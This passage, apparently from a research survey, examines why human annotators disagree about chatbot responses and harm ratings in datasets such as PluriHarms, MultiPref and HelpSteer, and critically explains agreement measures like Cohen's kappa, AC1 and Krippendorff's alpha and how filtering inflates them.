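In PluriHarms, nobody scored an identical prompt twice. Li and colleagues generated its prompts in sets of 11 variants, from harmless to clearly harmful, and kept at most two from each set. Two similar prompts may therefore differ in harmfulness by design. All 673 pairs of scores come from seven pairs of prompts, and Ghafouri and colleagues judged only three of these to be equivalent. In one of the other four, the first prompt asks how a school records and shares grades, and the second asks what personal details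 it keeps about pupils, so a person can score the second as more harmful without being inconsistent.

For the three equivalent pairs, an annotator's two scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. This happened in 5% of cases for two questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives and 24% for two requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems. One person scored the reactor requests 100 and 0. The average scores for those two requests were 80 and 65, so either the wording affected people's scores or many people saw a real difference between them.

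In the four pairs that weren't equivalent, people scored the milder prompt as more harmful by over 15 points in 7.9% of cases. Across both checks, 78 of 673 cases (11.6%) were strongly inconsistent. This is a better estimate of the problem than 35.7%, because the researchers read the prompts and considered which differences made sense. But it still rests on seven pairs and on one researcher's view of which prompt in each pair should count as worse.

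### What happens to the majority vote?

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that filtering out the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts, counting a score of 50 as the line between harmless and harmful. This sounds as if people who contradicted themselves had been deciding what counts as harmful. But the filter doesn't use repeated answers, or even the seven similar pairs. It uses the variation in a person's scores within a theme, such as privacy or child harm:

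$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{\text{variance of the person's scores within the theme}}{\text{expected variance in random sets of the person's scores}}$$

A ratio of 1 means that the person's scores vary as much within the theme as they do in a random selection of prompts. Most annotators averaged below 1. A low ratio could reflect a stable view of the theme, but it could also mean that the annotator doesn't distinguish between more and less harmful prompts. If five prompts on one theme get steadily more harmful, an annotator who scores them 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 has a high variance within the theme, while one who gives all five a 90 has none. If their other scores are similar, the first annotator gets a higher ratio and counts as less consistent, although that person's scores track the harm more closely. This matters for PluriHarms because it deliberately includes prompts at many levels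 of harm.

Annotators with low ratios gave harm scores averaging 13 points higher. The paper interprets this as evidence that inconsistent people are more permissive. The gap might also reflect bluntness, since people who call nearly everything in a theme very harmful have less room to vary their scores.

The 18.6% is hard to reproduce from the details in the paper. In the simulation, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators and took a majority vote. Drawing only from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%), and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. Together these make 28, or 18.7%, so the 18.6% may combine the two. Many of the prompts were also borderline by design, so a modest shift in who votes can easily change the verdict. The result shows that the choice of annotators matters, but not that the removed annotators lacked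 real preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing them would produce a better reward model.

### Were people just not paying attention?

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that boredom and careless clicking don't fully explain the inconsistent scores, because the inconsistencies persist among annotators who pass attention checks and score clear cases consistently. They add that inconsistency depends on wording and type of content, which wouldn't happen if people were only making random slips.

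The first point would be strong evidence, but the paper gives no separate figures for people who passed the checks. The second is weaker, because carelessness can also depend on content. People tend to skim greetings, for example. The researchers suggest that someone gave 47 to a reply that merely repeated the user's message because of inattention.

The greeting scores of 10, 50 and 100 could come from someone who wasn't paying attention or someone who had no preference, and the scores alone can't show which. More careful annotators would fix the first problem, but the second calls for dropping the question or letting people say that they have no preference.

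### What a second answer can reveal

Suppose 60% of the labels for a pair of answers favor A and 40% favor B. One explanation is that tastes are fixed, so 60% of people always choose A and the other 40% always choose B. Anyone who answers twice will then give the same answer both times. Two different people will agree if both prefer A or both prefer B, which has a probability of $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.52$.

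Alternatively, everyone may answer at random, with a 60% chance of choosing A each time. Two different people still agree 52% of the time, but the same person asked twice also gives the same answer only 52% of the time. Asking each person a second time distinguishes these explanations, which one label per person can't do.

Most real groups will fall somewhere in between. If each person has their own probability $p$ of choosing A, and answers independently each time, then

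$$\text{agreement with oneself} = \text{agreement between people} + 2\,\text{Var}(p)$$

where $\text{Var}(p)$ is the variance of that probability across people. If people in this example repeated their own answer 68% of the time, the variance would be $(0.68 - 0.52)/2 = 0.08$. That would fit a group in which half the people choose A about 88% of the time and the other half choose it about 32% of the time. Tastes would differ, but nobody's would be fixed.

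These calculations assume that the first answer doesn't affect the second. People may remember their first answer if the gap is short, and their tastes may have changed if it is long. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend placing at least 20 other items between repeats and giving each annotator at least 15 to 20 repeated items. Even 20 repeats give only a rough estimate of one person's self-agreement, since a measured rate of 70% would have a standard error of about 10 percentage points.

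Repeating a question also cannot distinguish weak preferences from firm preferences recorded with random errors. If everyone firmly prefers A, but slips or a faulty form flip a random 40% of the recorded answers to B, the data look exactly as they would if everyone had a weak preference for A.

| Cause of the 60/40 split | Same person asked twice | Two different people |
|---|---|---|
| 60% always choose A and 40% always choose B | 100% | 52% |
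| Everyone has a 60% chance of choosing A | 52% | 52% |
| Everyone firmly prefers A, but 40% of records flip | 52% | 52% |

Asking people more times doesn't help distinguish the last two rows, because both predict the same results for any number of repeats. But the best reply to send depends on which of the three cases is true. If tastes are fixed, sending everyone A disappoints 40% of people. If preferences are weak, the choice hardly matters. If preferences are firm but the records are faulty, A is right for everyone.

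Telling a weak preference from a firm one that was recorded wrongly requires a different kind of evidence. Researchers could show people their recorded choice and ask them to explain it, much as Weber-Genzel and colleagues had annotators reconsider their own reasons. Someone who clicked the wrong button would probably withdraw the choice, while someone with a weak preference might well defend it.

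## Why do annotators disagree about which response is better?

Researchers who can't ask annotators to explain their choices can read the two answers and look for possible reasons for disagreement. Zhang and colleagues did this for MultiPref, which has four annotators per pair of answers, and HelpSteer2, which has three to five.

The researchers call a pair of answers diverging if annotators disagreed about which was better and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. HelpSteer2's annotators scored answers rather than comparing them, so the researchers counted a one-point difference between a person's two scores as a slight preference and a larger difference as a significant one. Diverging pairs make up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2.

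This definition is broad because one dissenter is enough. If all annotators preferred the same answer in every pair but each clicked the wrong one 12% of the time, four annotators would split on 40% of pairs, so the 39% alone doesn't show that people want different things. Wrong clicks are less likely to explain the 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs in which each answer had at least one annotator who significantly preferred it. One wrong click would rarely produce this disagreement in HelpSteer2, because one annotator has to score the first answer at least two points above the second and another has to do the reverse.

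### Ten causes of disagreement

Zhang and colleagues read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and drew up a list of ten causes in four classes.

| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Underspecified request | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Response style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Response style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Response style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
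| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Mistakes in an answer | 14% | 24% |

The columns add up to 161% and 162% because disagreement over one pair can have several causes. Format covers cases like two comparisons of regional Chinese hot pots, one written as a numbered list and the other organized under headings. Complexity refers to how much a user needs to know to follow an answer. For example, one user had overheard the term "Schrodinger's cat" and wasn't sure what it meant, and one of the two answers mentioned the Copenhagen interpretation of quantum mechanics. Aesthetic taste covers cases like choosing between two recipes for refried beans in the style of "Jabberwocky".

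How often each cause of disagreement appears depends heavily on the prompts. Safety and choices between two refusals are common causes in MultiPref but absent from the HelpSteer2 sample, probably because MultiPref took some of its prompts from an Anthropic collection about harmful requests. A dataset of coding questions would presumably produce different figures.

The "errors" are the chatbot's mistakes, such as invented facts or garbled text. An annotator who overlooks an invented fact might withdraw the label once someone points out the mistake, in which case the label was an annotation error. Another annotator might notice the same mistake and still prefer that answer for its other merits. The 14% and 24% figures don't separate these cases. The list also has no category for annotators who clicked the wrong button or stopped reading halfway.

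Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual tastes rather than annotator errors. They report that factors like complexity, verbosity and underspecified prompts influence over 75% of disagreements. But the researchers assigned the causes themselves. When three of them sorted 50 new pairs from each dataset, their kappa was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2, counting only identical sets of causes as agreement. A measure that allows for partial overlap gave 0.68 and 0.62. The researchers also sorted at most 150 pairs per dataset by hand, so a figure of 38% could easily be 8 percentage points too high or too low.

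A bigger problem is that the analysis covers only the disputed pairs. Almost any two chatbot answers differ in length, so someone looking for a reason for a disagreement can usually point to length. If 38% of the undisputed pairs also differ noticeably in length, verbosity doesn't explain why annotators split on the disputed ones. The analysis is good evidence that many disputed pairs contain something reasonable people could disagree about, but weaker evidence that this caused the annotators to disagree.

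### Does the ambiguity lie in the item?

If features of the answers explain disagreement, some items may be ambiguous no matter who judges them or how the question is put. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) tested this in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* by changing the question. They recruited 33 annotators through a graduate computer science course to label 720 items from Anthropic's preference data, each with two answers. The same two people labelled each item in two formats at different times. In one, they scored single answers from 1 to 5 for "quality". In the other, they compared the two answers and chose whether one was a little or much better.

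Neither scoring answers nor comparing them produced clearly better agreement between annotators. Weighted kappa, which penalizes large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.48 for the scores and 0.43 for the comparisons. This is evidence against the common belief that comparing answers is easier than scoring them.

Dsouza and Kovatchev called an item ambiguous if its two labels were at least three points apart. For comparisons, they used a five-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". They found that 9.8% of items were ambiguous in the scores and 13% in the comparisons, but these were mostly different items. The overlap was 0.25, where 1 would mean that the same items were ambiguous in both formats, and the sizes of the disagreements in the two formats had a correlation of only 0.2. The researchers concluded that difficulty depends more on the design of the task than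 on the item.

The overlap is higher than chance would produce. Two unrelated sets of these sizes would overlap by about 0.11, or about 0.15 if a pair counts as ambiguous when either of its answers does. So disagreement depends at least somewhat on the item.

Ambiguity in the items could matter much more than the overlap between formats suggests, because two labels are weak evidence of how disputed an item is. Suppose 30% of items are contentious, and two annotators disagree on a contentious item one time in three and never on any other. Each format would then flag only 10% of all items, and only about a third of the items flagged in one format would also be flagged in the other, even though all the ambiguity lies in the items.

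More labels per item would help show how evenly people are split. Two annotators disagree half the time on an item that splits people 50/50 and 18% of the time on one that splits them 90/10, so a single disagreement is weak evidence of which kind of item it is. With ten annotators, both responses get at least three votes on 89% of the 50/50 items but only 7% of the 90/10 items.

Disagreement also means something different for scores than for comparisons. If one annotator scores two answers 5 and 4 while a harsher one scores them 2 and 1, they are three points apart on both answers but agree about which is better. If one gives 5 and 2 while the other gives 3 and 4, they would probably disagree in a comparison, yet their scores for each answer are only two points apart. Some of the low overlap follows from this difference in definition.

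No one repeated the task in the same format either, so the 0.25 has no baseline. When the same person judged an item in both formats, the preferred answer (or the tie) matched 60% of the time. When two different people used the same format, their judgments matched 54% of the time for scores and 59% for comparisons. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people who repeated a comparison after three days matched their first choice 68% of the time. That study had different people and answers, but it suggests that ordinary inconsistency could account for much of the apparent effect of format.

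Which items two annotators disagree on depends on the format, and perhaps on when they label them, so deleting those items from a dataset doesn't remove a fixed set of ambiguous ones.

### Different readings of one criterion

Dsouza and Kovatchev deliberately didn't define "quality", so their annotators may have been judging different things. Annotators can also interpret more specific words differently. Besides the "informative" and "emotionally supportive" readings of "helpful", Ghafouri and colleagues mention a third, "actionable". If a student tells a chatbot about failing an exam, one answer might explain the rules for resits, another might offer sympathy, and a third might set out what to do before Friday. Three annotators with different readings of "helpful" would each choose a different answer, even if they agreed about what each answer did well.

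Annotators can disagree because they interpret the question differently, which psychologists call measurement non-invariance. Asking each annotator the same question twice won't reveal this, because someone who reads "helpful" as "informative" will pick the more informative response both times.

*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) reports disagreement among three psychiatrists who scored 360 chatbot answers to invented mental health messages on eight criteria, from 1 to 5. One criterion, "boundaries and ethical disclaimers", measured how clearly an answer set out the limits of what a chatbot can do. On this criterion, one psychiatrist gave 332 answers a 2. Another gave 170 answers a 4, including 163 that the first had given a 2.

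Interviews showed why the two psychiatrists' scores differed. The stricter one gave high scores only when the chatbot explicitly reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional. The other required only that the answer suggest professional help and not claim to be therapy. The stricter psychiatrist would probably have appeared extremely reliable on a repeat test, since someone who nearly always gives a 2 will nearly always give it again. Averaging a 2 and a 4 gives a 3, which matches neither psychiatrist's judgement.

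Ghafouri and colleagues recommend three ways to detect whether groups of annotators understand a criterion differently. Differential item functioning analysis compares people with similar overall scores and looks for criteria on which they still differ. Factor analysis tests whether criteria rise and fall together in the same way for different groups. If one group's "helpful" scores rise and fall with its "accurate" scores while another's do so with its "kind" scores, the two groups probably understand "helpful" differently. These two methods need several items per criterion and a record of who gave each label. The third method, interviews, is slower but works even with only three people.

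Jafari and colleagues reported the correlation between empathy and boundaries scores for each psychiatrist, though they didn't run a factor analysis. The correlations were 0.90, 0.40 and 0.05. For the psychiatrist with the 0.90 correlation, the two criteria were almost the same thing. The psychiatrist with the 0.05 correlation nearly always gave a 2 for boundaries, which left little variation to correlate with empathy.

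Clearer instructions can help when annotators read a criterion differently, but they don't resolve differences in values. Jafari and colleagues see the boundaries dispute as a conflict of values about the proper role of AI. The interviews also fit a simpler explanation, that the two psychiatrists used different rules for awarding a 4. A shared rule might bring their scores together without settling whether a chatbot should issue the reminder.

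### Do experts agree more?

The psychiatrists had a 90-minute calibration session and a detailed rubric, yet their agreement was poor on all eight criteria. The intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the answers, ranged from 0.09 for boundaries to 0.30 for active listening. Across all the criteria it was 0.27, so about 73% of the variation came from the psychiatrists and from error.

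Counselling experts did no better in *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025), where eight to ten of them scored each simulated session. The figure for a single expert was 0.20 to 0.26 on four scales and 0.03 on a fifth, which covers how the counsellor handles a client's resistance to change. The simulated clients put up little resistance, so the experts had almost nothing to judge on that scale.

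Physicians agreed much better about whether chatbots had answered clinical questions correctly, with a mean kappa of 0.61 in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026). But the psychiatrists reached only 0.20 on correctness, so asking experts about facts rather than bedside manner does not ensure agreement. The range of answer quality may matter more. Two of the models the physicians assessed were right only 14% and 17% of the time, and experts agree more easily when many answers are plainly wrong.

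Agreement between the same annotators also varies by criterion. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts assessed emotional support from chatbots and reached a kappa of 0.80 on how far a reply soothed the user, but only 0.40 on how far it endorsed the user's view.

In MultiPref, two experts and two crowdworkers judged each pair of general chatbot answers. Jha (2026) found in *Whose Gold?* that the two experts disagreed on 50.1% of pairs, so a graduate degree in the subject doesn't produce a consensus. Jha also found that when the experts agreed with each other and so did the crowdworkers, which happened in 2,885 pairs, the two groups gave different labels to 23.6% of those pairs and named opposite winners in 9.2%.

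Chance alone could produce reversals at that rate, though they look like an effect of expertise. If there were no ties and every annotator, expert or not, picked the same favoured answer 80% of the time, the two groups would still name opposite winners in 11% of the pairs where each group was unanimous. Jha doesn't report the rate when the four annotators are divided at random instead of by expertise, which would show whether expertise matters. The groups may still differ, since three language models that Jha tested matched the crowdworkers' verdicts slightly more often than the experts'. The 9.2% measures how much the winner depends on which four people judged the pair, and only some unknown part of it is due to their training.

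### Age, gender and politics

If background explained most disagreement, people from the same group would mostly agree. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate chatbot replies to prompts about gender. Men rated the replies as 18% less toxic than women did, and people aged 51 to 60 rated them as 40.6% less helpful than younger people did. These percentages probably describe the odds of a higher rating, in which case the ratings themselves differed by less.

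Group membership shifts the average rating, but most of the disagreement is within each group. Krippendorff's alpha for toxicity, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.38 among both women and men, and between 0.33 and 0.44 among liberals, conservatives, White participants and Black participants.

A few individuals can also create an apparent group effect. If one harsh 60-year-old rates 50 comments, a careless analyst counts 50 pieces of evidence that older people are harsh. Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, accounted for this in datasets of offensive and hateful language by giving each annotator and each text its own baseline. In the two datasets they analysed in full, no annotator characteristic, such as age or gender, then had a clear effect of its own. Their method is designed to shrink small effects towards zero, so it can't rule those out. Some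 effects did appear for particular kinds of text. For example, the presence of hateful words affected older annotators' ratings more than younger annotators' ratings.

The text can affect labels far more than the person reading it. In *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025), differences between tweets accounted for 92% of the variance in sexism labels, and demographics and unexplained error accounted for the other 8%. The majority label among men matched the majority label among women only 74% of the time, so the 92% should not be read as a rate of agreement.

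Both studies are about harmful language, where identity is obviously relevant to the judgement. Xu and Jurgens note that demographic effects vary by task and are less consistent for less socially charged tasks, so they may be even weaker for a question about necklaces.

*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) provides the best evidence that people's backgrounds affect which models they prefer in everyday chatbot use. All three researchers work at Prolific, which also supplied the participants. The 23,404 participants, in the United States and Britain, compared pairs of models from a set of 28 in conversations on topics they chose. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One Mistral model ranked second among Britons aged 18 to 34 and tenth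 among those aged 55 and over.

These first-party labels are unusually valuable, but the age gap may not reflect a difference in taste. Older and younger people probably asked about different things, and a model could do better on one group's topics. Many of the lower-ranked models were also statistically indistinguishable, so a small change in the votes could move them several places. And a shift in rank doesn't measure how often two people of the same age disagree.

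*Beyond Demographics* (2025) trained language models to predict how particular people would rate a text and found that demographic details had less influence than individual identity. A person's own past choices should therefore capture what age and politics miss. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on chatbot preferences in *PRISM-X*, training one model to adapt to each PRISM participant's ratings and another on everyone's ratings together. Two years after the original study, 530 participants tried these two models, a generic model and one that received a description of the user, without knowing which was which. They preferred the two trained models, but adapting to the individual brought only a marginal gain over pooling everyone's ratings.

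People's tastes in chatbot answers may be mostly shared, but tastes can change in two years, and PRISM has only about 45 ratings per person to learn from. The original study also told its models to keep every reply under 50 words, a limit that even the short necklace answer would have exceeded. This left little room for disagreement over verbosity, the most common cause on Zhang and colleagues' list.

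## How is agreement measured, and what can the figures hide?

Dataset builders usually summarize how much annotators agree in a single number. The simplest is percentage agreement, the share of items that two annotators labelled the same way. It is easy to understand, but some matches happen by chance. Two people who each label nine queries in ten "informational" will agree on most queries even if they don't read them.

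Chance-corrected measures allow for this. The most common one for two annotators is Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is the observed agreement, and $P_e$ is the agreement expected if both annotators assigned labels at random but used each label as often as they actually did. The numerator is the agreement beyond chance, and the denominator is the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance agreement and negative for agreement below chance.

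### The same agreement, two very different kappas

Suppose Ana and Ben sort two sets of 100 queries into "informational" and "other", and agree on 84 queries in each set.

| | Lopsided set | Balanced set |
|---|---|---|
| Both say "informational" | 82 | 42 |
| Only Ana says "informational" | 8 | 8 |
| Only Ben says "informational" | 8 | 8 |
| Both say "other" | 2 | 42 |
| Percentage agreement | 84% | 84% |
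| Agreement expected by chance | 82% | 50% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.11 | 0.68 |

In the lopsided set, each annotator calls 90 queries "informational". By chance, both would say "informational" 81% of the time ($0.9 \times 0.9$) and "other" 1% of the time, so $P_e$ is 0.82 and kappa is $0.02/0.18$, or 0.11. In the balanced set, $P_e$ is 0.5 and kappa is $0.34/0.5$, or 0.68.

Statisticians disagree about whether the 0.11 shows a fault in kappa. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (Shankar and Bangdiwala, 2014) treats such results as a fault, and gives an example in which two raters agree on 90 cases out of 100 but kappa is −0.05. Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, call kappa biased in these conditions and prefer a measure called AC1. AC1 has the same form as kappa, but its estimate of chance agreement falls as the labels become more lopsided.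 For Ana and Ben's lopsided set, that estimate is 18% instead of kappa's 82%, and AC1 is 0.80. For the balanced set, AC1 is 0.68.

The low kappa, 0.11, seems the better description of the lopsided set, because an intent scheme is usually meant to pick out the unusual queries. Ana marked ten queries in that set as "other", and Ben agreed on only two of them. In the balanced set, he agreed on 42 of her 50. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha Reliability* (2021) describes zero reliability as the situation where observers can't tell the items apart, or assign values at random in line with the overall frequencies, and 0.11 is about right by that standard. AC1 is nevertheless higher for the lopsided set than for the balanced one, which is hard to accept if the labels are meant to pick out unusual queries.

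The kappa of 0.11 is also very uncertain. Because so few queries were exceptions, its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.14 to 0.36. If Ana and Ben had each marked as many exceptions as they did, but agreed on four instead of two, kappa would have tripled to 0.33. A team that wanted to know whether its annotators could recognize "other" queries would learn more by finding more of them than by debating the formula.

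Reporting more than one figure avoids much of the dispute. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) gives percentage agreement alongside chance-corrected measures, because nearly all labels can be "no" on a question such as whether a chatbot refused. Researchers can also calculate agreement separately for each category, an approach that Shankar and Bangdiwala trace to Cicchetti and Feinstein. Calculated this way, agreement in the lopsided set is 91% for "informational" and 20% for "other", compared with 84% for both in the balanced set.

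### Ordered scores, many annotators and missing labels

Plain kappa counts a 4 and a 5 as a disagreement just as serious as a 1 and a 5. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{ij} w_{ij} O_{ij}}{\sum_{ij} w_{ij} E_{ij}}$$

$O_{ij}$ is the share of items that the first annotator scored $i$ and the second scored $j$, $E_{ij}$ is the share expected by chance, and $w_{ij}$ is the penalty for that pair of scores. A linear penalty is the distance between the two scores. A quadratic penalty is the square of that distance, so a gap of four points counts 16 times as much as a gap of one.

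The choice of penalty can change kappa substantially. Suppose two annotators use all five scores equally often, match on 60 answers out of 100 and differ by one point on the other 40. For these same labels, plain kappa is 0.50, linear kappa is 0.75 and quadratic kappa is 0.90. To interpret a paper's "Cohen's kappa", readers need to know which weights it used.

Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to three or more annotators. The annotators can differ from item to item, but every item needs the same number of labels. The calculation uses the share of annotator pairs that agree on each item. If three of four annotators choose the long necklace answer, three of the six pairs agree, so that item contributes 0.5.

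Krippendorff's alpha has no such requirement. It compares disagreements instead of agreements:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the average distance between labels that different people gave to the same item, and $D_e$ is the average distance between two labels picked at random from the whole pool. For categories, the distance is 0 if two labels match and 1 if they don't. For scores, it can be the squared difference. Any item with at least two labels counts, so not everyone has to label every item.

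*Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to these measures, describes alpha as equivalent to Cohen's kappa when two annotators categorize every item. This is only approximately true, because alpha pools the annotators' labels while kappa keeps each annotator's frequencies separate. In one of Shankar and Bangdiwala's tables, one rater says yes to 60 of 100 cases and the other to 30, and they agree on 60. Kappa is 0.26 and alpha is 0.20. In another table, both raters say yes to 60 of 100 cases and again agree on 60, but kappa and alpha are both 0.17. Kappa is noticeably higher for the raters who say yes at different rates, which is odd for a measure of agreement.

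When an item can have several labels, as when a chatbot conversation contains several intents, alpha can use a distance that accounts for overlap. If one annotator chooses "Recommendation" and "Guidance" and another chooses only "Recommendation", they share one of the two labels, so the distance could be 0.5. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* instead generalizes Fleiss' kappa by summing the numerator and denominator separately across categories, and recommends also checking the value for each category.

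| Data | Suitable measure |
|---|---|
| Two annotators, one category per item | Cohen's kappa |
| Two annotators, ordered scores | Weighted kappa |
| Three or more labels on every item, always the same number | Fleiss' kappa |
| Any number of annotators, with labels missing | Krippendorff's alpha |
| Numerical scores | Intraclass correlation, or alpha with squared differences |
| Several labels per item | Alpha with partial credit, or the generalized Fleiss' kappa |

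Ordinary correlation is not on this list because it is unaffected by constant differences between annotators. If one annotator always scores two points below another, their scores correlate perfectly even though they never agree.

### Why there is no fixed threshold for "good" agreement

Many papers describe their kappa with words from a scale that Landis and Koch proposed in 1977, in which 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial" and anything higher is "almost perfect". Landis and Koch chose these boundaries by personal judgement, without evidence.

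Landis and Koch's boundaries for interpreting kappa don't track how good the annotators are. Suppose two annotators each label 85% of items correctly and make independent mistakes, spread evenly over the wrong categories. With two equally common categories, their kappa is 0.49. With five it is 0.66, and with the 77 categories of a dataset like BANKING77 it would be about 0.72. With two categories, one covering 90% of the items, kappa drops to 0.26. The same two annotators' agreement therefore ranges from "fair" to "substantial" on Landis and Koch's scale.

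The scale doesn't transfer to other measures either. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns that AC1 and kappa values aren't comparable and that Landis and Koch's labels are inappropriate for AC1. James cites Klie and colleagues' review of 591 language datasets, which found that many papers report kappa-type figures without accounting for category imbalance, sample size or annotator expertise.

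A single figure also averages over very different items. Ana and Ben's 16 disagreements in the balanced set could be scattered at random, or they could all involve the 20 shortest queries. Kappa is 0.68 either way, but in the second case the team knows which labels to distrust. In a handbook chapter, Artstein recommends using agreement studies to explore such patterns, not only to accept or reject an annotation scheme.

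Low agreement between individuals can also coexist with a fairly reliable average. If the intraclass correlation for one person's scores is $\rho$, then for the mean of $k$ people's scores it is

$$\rho_k = \frac{k\rho}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

Agreement among the psychiatrists who scored mental health answers was only 0.27. The mean score of ten such psychiatrists would have a reliability of about 0.79, but it would still contain any error that all ten share.

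### How selection raises agreement

Suppose five people label every item by flipping a coin. Any two of them agree on about half the items, so kappa is about zero. But five flips always include at least three heads or at least three tails. If a dataset builder keeps only the three most similar labels for each item, the remaining labels for each item all match. Kappa is then 1, even though the labels still contain no information about the items.

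The effect is slightly weaker for ordered scores. If five people score each answer from 0 to 4 at random, keeping only the three closest scores gives a quadratic kappa of about 0.82, calculated over every possible combination. Deleting disputed items has a similar effect, even when the remaining items keep all their labels. With three random scores per answer, deleting every answer whose highest and lowest scores differ by more than two points raises quadratic kappa from 0 to 0.50 and removes 48% of the answers.

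NVIDIA used both kinds of selection in HelpSteer2 and in the two preference datasets that followed it. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) collected three scores for each answer, and two more if the first three disagreed strongly. It kept the three that agreed most, then removed prompts where the remaining helpfulness scores for either answer were still more than two points apart. The later datasets use the same approach for comparisons, scored from −3 ("Response 1 is much better") to 3 ("Response 2 is much better"). All figures in this table are quadratic kappas.

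| Dataset | What annotators judged | Early or raw labels | Intermediate stage | After all filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | Helpfulness of one answer | 0.465 | 0.706 | 0.791 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | Which of two answers is better | 0.489 | 0.843 | 0.878 |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | Which of two answers is better | Not reported | Not reported | 0.890 |

The rows for helpfulness and preference aren't comparable, because scoring one answer and comparing two are different judgements, made on different scales and filtered differently.

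In the HelpSteer2 row, the effects of better labelling and selection are hard to separate. Before agreement reached 0.706, the builders and their contractor clarified the guidelines for awkward cases, had people review each annotation at least twice, removed annotators who often disagreed with others, and kept the three closest scores for each sample. They eventually excluded about half of all the annotations, some of them after that point. In conference slides, Wang and colleagues credit the rise from 0.465 to 0.706 to work on how annotators interpreted the guidelines, although the paper lists selection among the causes. Samples had 3.41 annotators on average, so probably only about a fifth of them had extra labels to drop. Picking the closest three therefore raised agreement much less than in the example with random scores.

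The preference figures are easier to interpret because *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) reports agreement both on the raw labels and after filtering. Keeping the three most similar preferences and removing the 10% of tasks that still had a wide spread raised kappa from 0.489 to 0.843, and removing the 22% of samples whose average rounded to zero raised it to 0.878. No one relabelled any data between these steps, so the whole rise comes from selection.

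The builders' slides justify this with the example of an answer scored 0, 0, 0, 0 and 4 for helpfulness. The mean is 0.8, which matches no annotator's score, while the three closest scores average 0. The builders also wanted clean data for training reward models but recognized that some differences come from taste, so they chose the two-point limit as a compromise. Dropping the 4 makes sense if it was a slip, but a median would also have given 0 without deleting anyone's score.

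The same rule can hide a real split. If two people give a pair of answers −3 and three give it 3, the three closest labels are all 3, so the released data show unanimous, strong agreement. A dissenter may be the one who understood the user, as often happened in Chu and colleagues' study of conversational search.

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) again kept the three closest labels for the newest dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference*, and removed items where these were more than two points apart. They attribute the agreement figure of 0.890 to the combination of stricter recruitment, quality control and filtering. Recruitment was certainly stricter, since annotators needed a relevant degree for science and mathematics, work experience for code, and fluency for other languages. But the main text gives no agreement figure from before filtering, so readers can't tell how much each cause contributed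 to the 0.890.

Annotators' use of the scale may also have contributed. The 0.890 includes items with an overall tie, so it should be compared with the earlier preference dataset's 0.843, not its 0.878. The final preferences also vary more than in the earlier dataset, with a standard deviation of 1.95 compared with 1.72. Kappa measures disagreement relative to variation of this kind, so the wider spread alone would have raised 0.843 to roughly 0.88 if disagreements had stayed the same size. The builders suggest that one contractor may have trained its annotators, deliberately or not, to give stronger judgements. Clearer differences between the answers could have had the same effect.

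### Teams that agree with themselves

Agreement can also rise because a team invents rules that nobody else would. In *Common Law Annotations* (Lee, DeLucia and colleagues, 2023), six pairs of researchers scored chatbot replies from 1 to 5 for appropriateness, information content and humanlikeness. Every pair started from the same one-sentence definitions.

The partners in each of the six pairs scored 50 replies separately, then discussed their differences in a recorded half-hour call. Two pairs rescored the same replies in a new order until their average linear kappa passed 0.7, then moved on to new ones. Their agreement dropped on the new replies, though they needed fewer rounds to recover. Presumably they had partly learned how to score those particular 50 replies. The other four pairs received new replies every round and never reached 0.7.

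The two successful pairs agreed more within themselves than with each other, because they had settled on different meanings. For information content, one pair scored how specific a reply was, while the other considered its length and whether it was factually correct. Of the remaining four pairs, two gave low scores to replies that added nothing new, while the other two gave at least a 3 to any relevant reply. Agreement between groups was highest for appropriateness, since everyone took it to mean that a reply made sense in context.

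Lee and colleagues then gave the guidelines to crowdworkers, after checking in a pilot that each worker agreed well with the researchers. The next table shows kappa between workers who used guidelines from the two successful pairs.

| Guidelines the workers used | Appropriateness | Information content | Humanlikeness |
|---|---|---|---|
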